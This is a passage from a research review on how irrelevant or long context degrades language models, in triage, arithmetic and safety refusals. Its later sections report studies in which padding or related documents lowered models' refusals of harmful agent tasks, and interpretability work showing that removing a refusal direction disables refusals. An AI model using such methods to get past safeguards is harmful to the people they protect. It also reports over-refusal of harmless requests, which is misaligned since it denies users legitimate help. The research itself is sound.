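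Patients play down their own symptoms too. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) separates a patient's condition from how the patient reports it. The right urgency depends only on the condition, so a model that recognises that a patient habitually plays down symptoms should allow for this. Among seven open models, the larger ones identified the patient's reporting style more reliably but often failed to use it to judge urgency better. They tended to push moderately urgent cases towards the extremes, whereas ChatGPT Health mostly erred towards the middle. The models made worse judgements when they took part in the conversation than when they read the same evidence.

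### The same emergencies in four formats

Ramaswamy and colleagues' most widely reported finding is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 responses to four vignettes: the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios, each with and without data. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how far such results depend on how researchers ask the question.

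They ran the plain version of all 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using four prompt formats. Each prompt gave the same facts in either the original wording or an ordinary patient's words, and either demanded a single letter, as the original prompt did, or let the model answer freely. Two AI judges converted the free answers into letters. The table shows how often the models sent the four emergency patients to the emergency department, and gives both counts where the judges disagreed.

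| Case | Original wording, letter | Patient's wording, free answer | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with data | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with data | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 |
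| Under-triage overall | 17% | 50% | 35% | 21% |

The judges gave every free-text answer that counted as under-triage the letter for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the typical answer advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The four-point scale has no letter for this combination of advice. In one format, one judge counted one of the six answers about this patient as an emergency recommendation, while the other counted five.

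This seriously undermines the 52 per cent as an estimate of how often AI models miss emergencies. The rate on the same four cases varied between 17 and 50 per cent with the format, so it can't be a fixed property of the models. A physician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. And the vignettes without data had the same correct answers as the versions with data, which may be unfair in both directions. For example, some of the patients whom ChatGPT Health needlessly sent to a doctor had no test results to show that staying at home was safe.

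The results also fit poorly with the theory that normal values lead models to under-triage. With the original prompt, all 24 responses to the emergencies with data were correct, and all 8 errors came from the asthma case without data. Across all 60 vignettes, the models were more accurate with data than without, both in the original format (86.7 against 76.9 per cent) and in free answers in the patient's wording (84.7 against 72.6 per cent). In those free answers, incorrect advice on vignettes with data was more often too urgent than not urgent enough.

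But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not overturn the five ketoacidosis errors. The fairest comparison is with ChatGPT Health's answers to the four plain versions, one of which rated the urgency too low. Even that comparison is fragile, because the plain version of the asthma case without data was the only one of its 16 variants that ChatGPT Health sent to the emergency department. Each format also produced new answers, so a difference between formats can reflect a change in the advice as well as in the scoring.

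The main replication also doesn't test the effect of the relatives' remarks, because the plain versions contain none. A smaller test by the same group does, using two models and all 16 variants of each of the two emergencies without data. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 7 of the 16 asthma variants and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis variants, and its answers varied especially when the message contained a minimising remark. Some models may therefore be affected by such remarks even when the emergency is clear.

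### What happens inside a model

A model can under-triage a case because it fails to detect the danger, or because it detects the danger but chooses a multiple-choice answer that doesn't reflect it. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated which of these happens in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* They tested three small open models: two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Each model saw the same 60 cases with and without about 55 tokens of multiple-choice instructions at the end.

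The researchers first used sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal states, which are long lists of numbers, into features that each ideally correspond to one recognisable thing. They selected three features per model that respond to medical text. These features were active on the patient's story in both formats. At the last token before the model chose a letter, the medical features were inactive in all 60 cases, and most of the features that were active there peak on the multiple-choice instructions.

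A feature for medical text doesn't measure urgency, so the researchers also trained probes to identify the emergencies. They evaluated the probes by the chance that a random emergency is ranked above a random non-emergency, where 0.5 is guessing. On the patient's story, the probes scored between 0.95 and 1.00. At the last token before the letter, they scored 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen.

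Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that a wrong letter is poor evidence that a model failed to detect the emergency, but their results don't show that models detect the danger and then lose that information just before answering. The probes' performance fell by about as much when the prompt contained no multiple-choice instructions, so the format can't explain the fall. Qwen also chose an acceptable letter in 45 of the 60 cases even though its probe performed close to chance, so the probe missed information the model still used. When the researchers altered the features linked to the format in the smaller Gemma, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. The study also compared formats and did not add or remove reassuring details.

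### Changes of wording

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should carry no medical information, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or a more dramatic tone. They gave the altered messages to four models, including GPT-4, and compared the change in advice with the change from rerunning the original message.

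The altered wording changed the advice about managing at home in an extra 7.3 per cent of cases on average. The rate at which models wrongly moved patients towards managing at home rose by 4.1 percentage points. Colourful language had the largest effect, changing an extra 12.9 per cent of answers.

The reduced-care rate counts only shifts towards less care, so it would rise even if just as many patients were shifted towards more care. The increase does not by itself show a general drift towards less care. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the results as brittleness and warn against expecting a particular change to the input to shift advice reliably in one direction.

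Later work supports the warning. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on cases with the patient's gender or tone changed. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the altered wording often made this worse. If a dramatic or anxious tone makes a model send more people to a doctor, an irrelevant detail has distorted its advice without being reassuring.

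A change of wording can accidentally alter the medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. The models' accuracy still fell, by 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B to 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but selecting cases where their advice was consistent almost guaranteed that their accuracy would change little, so the models' losses are more informative than the contrast with physicians.

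### Irrelevant medical facts

Other tests add a sentence that mentions a medical term but has nothing to do with the patient. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) took questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and had GPT-4o write such a sentence for each, using a term from one of the wrong answers. Some sentences used the term figuratively, and others applied it to a bystander, such as a relative or a pet.

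In one example, a man who smells of alcohol has slurred speech and an unsteady walk. The added detail is that a friend of his aunt carries sweets because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o took the sweets as evidence that the patient had low blood sugar and chose that diagnosis. In another example, a patient jokes that a novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA, and GPT-4o called this a "crucial" hint about which virus was responsible.

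Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 17.9 per cent with bystander sentences and by 2.2 to 17.8 per cent with figurative ones. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference, nor did additional training on medical text. GPT-4o's use of the word "hint" suggests one reason. Nearly every sentence in an exam question has a purpose, and a model that has learned this will look for a purpose in the sentence about the aunt's friend too. The same assumption may explain part of the dilution effect in people. Models might apply it less strongly to patients' messages, which are much less tidy than exam questions, but these tests can't show whether they do.

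In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made the distractors much more harmful by writing eight candidates for each wrong answer and keeping the one that most misled a separate model. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 percentage points, compared with 7 to 13 on the earlier distractors. This is a stress test, and ordinary irrelevant remarks would do less damage. The most capable models in the 2025 study, including OpenAI's o3, were the hardest to distract, so today's leading models probably lose even less.

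With a distractor present, models were 2.4 to 3.6 times as likely to choose the wrong answer it was written to favour. Dilution would instead weaken the evidence for the right answer without favouring any particular wrong one. Whether a distractor makes a patient seem safer depends on which wrong answer it suggests.

Hong and colleagues also found that the models' internal states often reflect the mismatch between a distractor and the rest of the case. They compared the model's internal representation of each sentence with its representation of the rest of the case. When adding a distractor changed an answer from right to wrong, the distractor was the sentence that fitted worst 78 to 93 per cent of the time. In one written answer, Llama-3.1-8B called a remark about a parrot's teardrop-shaped feathers a red herring but then used it as a clue.

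When the researchers blocked all attention to the added sentence, average accuracy across four models rose from 40.8 to 64.4 per cent, close to the level without the sentence. A cruder repair, which switched off the parts of the attention mechanism that earlier work had linked to distraction, raised accuracy to 58.8 per cent, but only by making the models avoid whatever the sentence suggested. When the sentence suggested the right answer, the same repair cut accuracy from 78.5 to 32.9 per cent.

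## Irrelevant sentences in ordinary reasoning tasks

Irrelevant details also cause language models to make mistakes on questions unrelated to medicine or safety. School arithmetic is convenient for studying this because every problem has one right answer and researchers can control exactly what they add.

### One extra sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school maths problems, just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago, which does not change the answer of 24.

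OpenAI's Codex, prompted with one example worked out step by step, solved 95 per cent of the original problems and 72.4 per cent of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved only 6 of the 100 problems no matter which sentence the researchers added. A common error was to use the irrelevant number in the calculation.

Some of this fall probably comes from how Shi and colleagues chose the 100 problems. They kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, whereas the same prompt scored about 60 per cent on an unselected set. Some of the successes were therefore probably lucky, and any change of wording might have undone them. But selection can't explain why the sentence's topic mattered so much. Accuracy was 80.7 per cent when the sentence was off-topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1 per cent when it was on-topic.

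Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4 to 77.8 per cent, and putting an irrelevant sentence in the worked example raised it to 76.8. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts helped more, giving 88.1 per cent. At least one of the 20 attempts was right for 99.7 per cent of the problems, so the extra sentence made the right answer less likely but rarely made the model fail on every attempt.

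### Newer reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, do much better on this test. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini the hardest of the 2023 sentences. Accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

Harder distractors still caused errors. In one test, the prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, added up to five mathematical statements about them, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 almost always answered correctly when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to 85–90 per cent when the researchers made it reason for longer. DeepSeek-R1 chose how long to reason. With five distractors, it was right in about 70 per cent of its shortest attempts and 30 per cent of its longest.

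An attempt that has already gone wrong may take longer to finish, so the DeepSeek result doesn't show that long reasoning causes the error. When the researchers set the reasoning length themselves, longer reasoning didn't lower DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, but it did lower Claude Opus 4's, which makes a causal effect more plausible for that model. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points.

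Smaller reasoning models are less robust. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of Bengali maths problems, found that they lost 14.2 to 19.9 points when the problems contained distractors, and used about five times as many tokens as standard models.

### Distraction by similar content

A distractor makes a problem longer as well as more confusing. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) separated these effects by comparing distractors with two kinds of filler of the same length, one with a number and one without. In an invented example about selling eggs, the distractor might be that five of the eggs are brown. One filler would mention a 5 painted on the barn, and the other would describe the barn without any number. They also tested a version with a relevant clause that required one more step of calculation. The table shows how many percentage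 points of accuracy three models lost when they reasoned step by step.

| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler without numbers | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Filler with the distractor's numbers | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Relevant clause that adds a step | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Distractor | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

An irrelevant clause lowered performance about 3 to 4.5 times as much as one that made the problem harder. Length made almost no difference here, and the presence of an unneeded number accounts for less than a third of the drop. The rest comes from what the clause appears to mean. The researchers picked the more plausible distractors from a set of candidates, so these were not typical remarks.

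*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ranking across eleven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 with nothing added, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with a distractor written to resemble the question. The ranking didn't hold everywhere. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, Gemini lost 4 to 6 points with every kind of addition, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0 to about 70 with random material and to 41.4 with distractors resembling the question.

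Similar content can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes a model that continued a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt also included a sentence about Russia and Russian, "Spanish" was among the model's top answers.

Distractors seem to do more harm in longer texts, and length seems to do more harm when there are distractors. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) reports tests of 18 models carried out for Chroma. Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to process everything. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are a problem, but it published the code for repeating the tests.

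The researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked models a question that the sentence answered, such as what the best writing advice from a college classmate was. The distractors were similar sentences that didn't answer the question, such as ones about a professor's advice or the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. This part of the study used only one hidden sentence for each of two subjects, so it can't show how large the effect is in general.

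Models also did better when Hong, Troynikov and Huber shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when they left the essays intact. Both versions contained the same sentences, so length can't explain the difference, and the researchers did not identify the cause.

They also asked the models 306 questions about chat histories, giving them either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. But the full histories contained some distractors and required the model to find the relevant parts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. In the Claude models, much of the gap came from declining to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did.

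### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from that of distraction. They put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to about 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate run, they checked that the model could still find the facts and the question by asking it to recite them word for word. At the greatest length, Llama-3.1-8B recited them correctly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2 per cent.

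The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, the prompt stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly worked out that x2 is 100, but then wrote that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

Even spaces can take some attention away from the facts, so in the next test Du and colleagues masked the filler to prevent the model from attending to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy on school arithmetic still fell from 86.1 to 66.5 per cent for Llama and from 64.5 to 49.4 per cent for Mistral-7B. On a task that only required adding three numbers from a list, Llama's accuracy fell from 97 to 47 per cent.

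After masking, the only difference from the short prompt is that the question is further from the facts. Du and colleagues therefore also put the spaces before the facts, which kept the distance the same. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for Mistral, but in this version the model could attend to the spaces. Because neither test removed both distance and competition for attention, the falls could come from distance in the masking test and from the spaces in the other. The title's claim about length alone is therefore a little too strong.

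The masking tests used only two small open models. With up to 30,000 unmasked spaces, GPT-4o's score fell by about 7 to 9 points on school arithmetic and did not fall on the adding task, while Gemini 2.0's score on school arithmetic rose by 6 to 9 points.

The length of irrelevant text still affects more recent models on difficult problems. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested models on 400 olympiad problems with long passages of Shakespeare placed before them. The accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8 to 64.0 per cent, and the model wrote about half as much reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 80.3 per cent.

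Rodionov and colleagues saw no sign of confusion in the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, which briefly dismissed the Shakespeare as irrelevant and went on to the problem. It took almost as long to reach a first answer as it did without the Shakespeare, but wrote 36 per cent less afterwards, when it would normally check its work. To rule out differences in the reasoning itself, they cut the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and had the model continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens 21 per cent of the time with no irrelevant text, and 46 per cent of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The irrelevant text also made the model more confident in the same unfinished solutions.

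Distractors that resemble the question have the opposite effect on the amount of reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned for longer, and less accurately, as the resemblance increased. This is good evidence that similar content and length alone harm performance in different ways.

### What could explain the errors

Competition for attention is a good explanation for why distractors cause errors. Qu and Gomes copied Llama's internal states from a problem with filler into the same problem with a distractor. Doing this before layer 22 of 80 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it hardly helped. Their earlier tests had linked the layers in between to choosing which calculations to perform, so the distractor seems to affect that choice rather than the arithmetic.

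They then identified 134 attention heads (separate attention computations within a layer) that steered the model away from using the distractor. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51 per cent of the failures. Doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads in other layers corrected 19 per cent, so only part of the improvement depends on these particular heads. In the medical tests, blocking attention to the distractor restored most of the lost accuracy, which also supports the competition explanation. But competition can't explain the drops in performance with masked filler, which received no attention.

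Models may make these errors because they have learned from school problems, which rarely contain irrelevant numbers, to expect every detail to matter. The same expectation may have misled them on the medical exam questions. Gema and colleagues observed that models' reasoning tended to work through all the information in the prompt, and the harm done by plausible clauses fits this explanation well. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, that training on problems with strong distractors improves performance, even on unfamiliar types of problem, which also fits. A learned expectation would presumably work by directing attention to every detail, so this explanation is compatible with competition for attention, and the experiments do not separate the two.

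Du and colleagues favour a different explanation for the effect of length: models see relatively few training examples where the facts are far from the question. Rodionov and colleagues tested a related idea by training a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model then reasoned for about as long with irrelevant text as without it, but its accuracy recovered much less. With 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, the accuracy loss shrank from 3.1 to 2.3 points, while with an unrelated conversation of the same length it grew from 5.4 to 6.3. Unfamiliar inputs therefore explain the shorter reasoning better than they explain the errors.

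### Risks that nobody asks about

Each of these tests includes a question that indicates which facts matter. Safeguards, however, often have to detect facts that the user's question doesn't point to. For instance, the banner in ChatGPT Health was supposed to appear in response to suicidal thoughts in a message that asked about test results.

This also limits the remedies. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the copy alone, which raised its accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent at about 26,000 tokens. But if someone asks for help with an email that mentions a carbon monoxide alarm in passing, a model using this procedure might copy out the facts about the email's purpose and leave out the alarm.

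None of these experiments directly tests whether irrelevant context stops a model from noticing a risk that nobody asked about. *Lost in the Noise* includes questions about social bias and self-preservation, and Lee and colleagues conclude that random material is enough to bypass guardrails. Their main example is a fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the bias questions, but their results list the 60.5 under look-alike distractors, and random documents lowered the score only to 90.0. An unrelated chat history did reduce Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the self-preservation questions from 84.4 to 53.7, but the prompt there is explicitly about the subject being tested.

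The closest thing to a model noticing something unprompted is an incidental observation in *Context Rot*. *Context Rot* asked models to copy a long series of identical words with one odd word in it, such as "apples" among thousands of repetitions of "apple". Claude Opus 4 sometimes pointed out the odd word before copying the text, typically when the series had at least 2,500 words. But the odd word is relevant to the task of making an exact copy, and it stands out much more in a uniform series than a danger does in an ordinary email.

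A direct test could use the email about the alarm. Researchers would ask one group of models to shorten the email, and would count how many warn the sender. They would ask another group whether anyone in the email is in danger. If adding harmless paragraphs reduced the warnings but not the correct answers, the models could still identify the danger but would be failing to mention it unasked.

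## Refusals when a request sits in a long benign context

In the email about the carbon monoxide alarm, the user mentions the danger in passing and asks about something else. A harmful request is simpler to handle, since the model only has to decline it. Several groups have tested whether models still decline harmful requests when the prompt also contains thousands of words of harmless text. Some models refuse less often, some more often, and others hardly change.

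### Harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested four models as agents that carried out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a search engine. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that covers areas such as fraud and disinformation and simulates the tools, so nothing reaches the outside world. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call, so that any later failure would come from the padding and not from the difficulty of the task.

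The padding added to the tasks was up to 200,000 tokens long and consisted of random tokens, fiction, articles about the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks. Only the random tokens and the fiction are clearly irrelevant. An article about propaganda could affect how a model judges a disinformation task, and some of the other tasks were themselves harmful. The padding went either before or after the task. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after it.

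| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Halved, from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to somewhere between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried on these tasks |

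The range for Grok reflects an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract reports a fall to about 10 per cent, but the results section describes the final rate as half the original 80 per cent.

GPT-4.1-nano refused more often when padding was added, whereas refusals should fall in every model if padding simply diluted the harmful request. On the easiest version of the benchmark, it went from refusing about 2 of the 44 tasks to about 18, which is too large a change to be chance. But it refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the models differ because their developers trained them differently. The companies that provide access to the models may also run their own filters, in which case some of the refusals came from those filters.

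Random tokens are also very strange input, so a model might refuse because the prompt looks corrupted. That would tell us little about how it handles a harmful request at the end of a long, ordinary document. The comparison between kinds of padding measures how much of the harmful task the models completed, not how often they refused. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most with fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens, and other tasks.

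Task performance declined more slowly in both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Padding after the task separates the instructions from the point where the model starts work, and this distance was one possible cause of the errors that Du and colleagues saw with masked filler.

### Refusing, failing and complying

An agent can respond to a harmful task by refusing it, completing it, or trying and failing. Researchers need to count both refusals and completions, because a failed attempt looks dangerous if they count only refusals and safe if they count only completions. They also need the agent's score on similar harmless tasks to see how much of the failure comes from a lack of ability.

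At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero on harmless tasks, so it was very unlikely to complete a harmful one, however rarely it refused. The fall in its refusals matters more at shorter lengths. Refusals began to fall after 5,000 tokens of padding, and Grok could still do the tasks until somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Even while it could still do them, its score on harmful tasks stayed close to its score without padding.

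GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell by about two-thirds, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in safety. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95 to 60 per cent, a factor of 0.63, and its score on harmless tasks fell by half. Multiplying 0.63 by 0.5 gives 0.32, so these two changes are enough to explain the fall, and the model's reduced ability to complete tasks contributed more than its increased refusals. The calculation is rough because the harmless score may itself include some refusals, and a model that refuses halfway through a task keeps credit for the steps it has finished.

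DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to a real loss of safety. It remained competent, and its score on harmful tasks rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, possibly because it refused slightly less often.

Even a real refusal may have nothing to do with harm. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on harmless questions with false premises, where the best answer corrects the mistake. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from zero in a context of 2,000 tokens to 89.6 per cent at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's reached 78.8 per cent at 512,000. Hadeliya and colleagues came to suspect that refusals they had counted were also unrelated to harm, and note that Grok 4 Fast may also refuse harmless tasks.

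Newer agents still have this problem. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on tasks where following the user's instructions causes a harm that is apparent only from what is on the screen. At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol carried out the harm in just 0.2 per cent of runs, but in 93 per cent it looped until it ran out of steps. Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8 to 32.5 per cent of the matched harmless tasks, so some of its caution was over-refusal.

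*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. It found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032), so researchers cannot estimate one from the other. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7 per cent of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7 per cent of the harmful ones.

The timing of an agent's refusal also matters. In *When Refusals Fail*, some refusals came after the model had called one or more tools. An agent that gathers private information and then declines to publish it has already done part of the harm, but it counts the same in the refusal rate as one that declined at once. Late refusals were a small share overall but a larger share in long contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast, so padding may delay a refusal without preventing it.

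### LongSafety and related documents

In *LongSafety*, published earlier in 2025, Lu, Cheng and colleagues reported a much more uniform decline. Their benchmark has 1,543 cases, each combining a harmful instruction with a document averaging 5,424 words. Crowd workers searched the internet for documents on subjects such as fraud or self-harm, then wrote three instructions for each document. The researchers kept the one most likely to produce an unsafe answer.

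Sixteen models received the instruction alone and with the document added. The share of safe answers fell in every model, by 12.2 to 60.8 percentage points. However, the test with the document was stricter. A model had to answer safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after, whereas it needed only one safe answer when there was no document.

This rule lowers the score even if the document has no effect. A model that answers safely 90 per cent of the time would pass both attempts only 81 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent. The last column of the table applies this calculation to five models. Real attempts at the same instruction probably have the same outcome more often than independent ones would, so the rule alone should lower a model's score by less than the column implies.

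| Model | Safe with instruction alone | Safe with document | Two independent attempts, no effect of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The rule could explain most of the fall in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B, but less than a third of the fall in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B ranked second of the eight open models on the short version and seventh on the long one, so the short test poorly predicted its behaviour with documents.

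Each document was about the subject of the harmful instruction, so the context was not irrelevant either. Some instructions, such as summarising the methods in a text, hardly make sense without a document, so a model can't do much harm when given the instruction alone. But this can't be the main reason for the decline, because the rate for question answering, which depends much less on a document, fell by about as much (from 79.9 to 46.3 per cent) as the rate for summarising (from 54.8 to 25.3 per cent).

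In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing irrelevant context, Lu and colleagues gave four models 400 of the instructions, each with no document, random words, a document from a different category of harm, and the original document. For each instruction, the three added texts were the same length. All four models were least safe with the original, related document. The content made a considerable difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the two Llama models did almost as badly with random words. The unrelated documents still dealt with another kind of harm, so they were less benign than the novels that Hadeliya and colleagues used.

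The researchers also varied the length of the related text, always keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The two GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words, then changed little as the text grew to 8,000. One plausible reason for the drop in safety is that a document about fraud makes a harmful instruction look like routine work on a text. The document may also supply material that the model only has to rearrange.

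### Tests of newer models

More recent models do much better when the harmful request is explicit. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 harmful requests, word for word, at random points in text from unrelated books. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100 per cent with no book text, 96 per cent with 16,000 tokens and 95 per cent with 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100 per cent at every length. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72 per cent at 16,000 tokens and 55 per cent at 64,000. Without it, the average at 64,000 tokens would be 97 per cent.

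These scores are generous because an AI judge rated each response from 1 to 5 for how fully it carried out the harmful request, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. A partly useful answer therefore counted as safe, as did a response from a model that never found the request in the book. When Fu and colleagues hid harmless requests in the same way, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, handled 95 per cent correctly with no book text and only 75 per cent at 64,000 tokens, so it probably missed some of the harmful requests too. But only 1 of its 100 responses to the harmful requests was unsafe, so it must have declined nearly all of those it found.

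The models were much less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim, although more reasoning at run time reduced these failures in one of them, gpt-oss-120b. *SEAM* found a similar contrast in computer-use agents. General models carried out the on-screen harm in 70.9 to 91.6 per cent of cases without step-by-step reasoning, and in 17.5 to 51.9 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction cut the rate to between 1.1 and 22.0 per cent on the same screens. Those models could evidently respond to the danger when the user stated it, but they often failed to pick it out of the surrounding material, as with the alarm in the email.

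In agents, ordinary work done beforehand may make refusals more likely. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, each placed after a chosen number of routine tasks, such as checking an account balance or listing files. A cold start is a session that begins with the harmful request, and a safety gap in such sessions is the opposite of what dilution predicts. Routine tasks are more realistic than random tokens, but they change more than the length of the context. When the harmful request arrives, the context already shows the agent using the same tools and doing what the user asked, and examples of compliance can themselves affect a model.

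### Recognising harm and acting on it

Interpretability researchers have proposed an explanation for how a model could recognise a request as harmful and still not refuse it. As the model processes the request, it forms an internal representation of harmfulness. A partly separate signal that makes refusal more likely builds up at the formatting tokens after the user's message. This signal shifts the probabilities of the first few words of the answer, which largely determine the rest. Added context could interfere at any of these steps.

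To measure the signals, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its internal state at the same point in each. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

direction = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

The further a new state lies along this direction, the stronger the signal. Measuring the signal shows only that it correlates with refusals. To test whether it causes them, researchers change the state artificially and check whether the answer changes.

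*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one direction from a model's internal states largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the claim that there is only one such direction. It identifies several that raise the refusal rate by similar amounts but produce different styles of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information.

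These results don't show whether the signal represents harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting, and included requests that the model had handled wrongly. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but by the end of the prompt they resembled the harmless requests that it answered. This is correlational evidence that the model represents harm before it settles on a response.

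Their causal test is more convincing. They took harmless instructions and appended a question about whether the instruction could cause harm, which the models had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The models normally replied "No", but adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", even though either direction could make the models refuse a harmless request.

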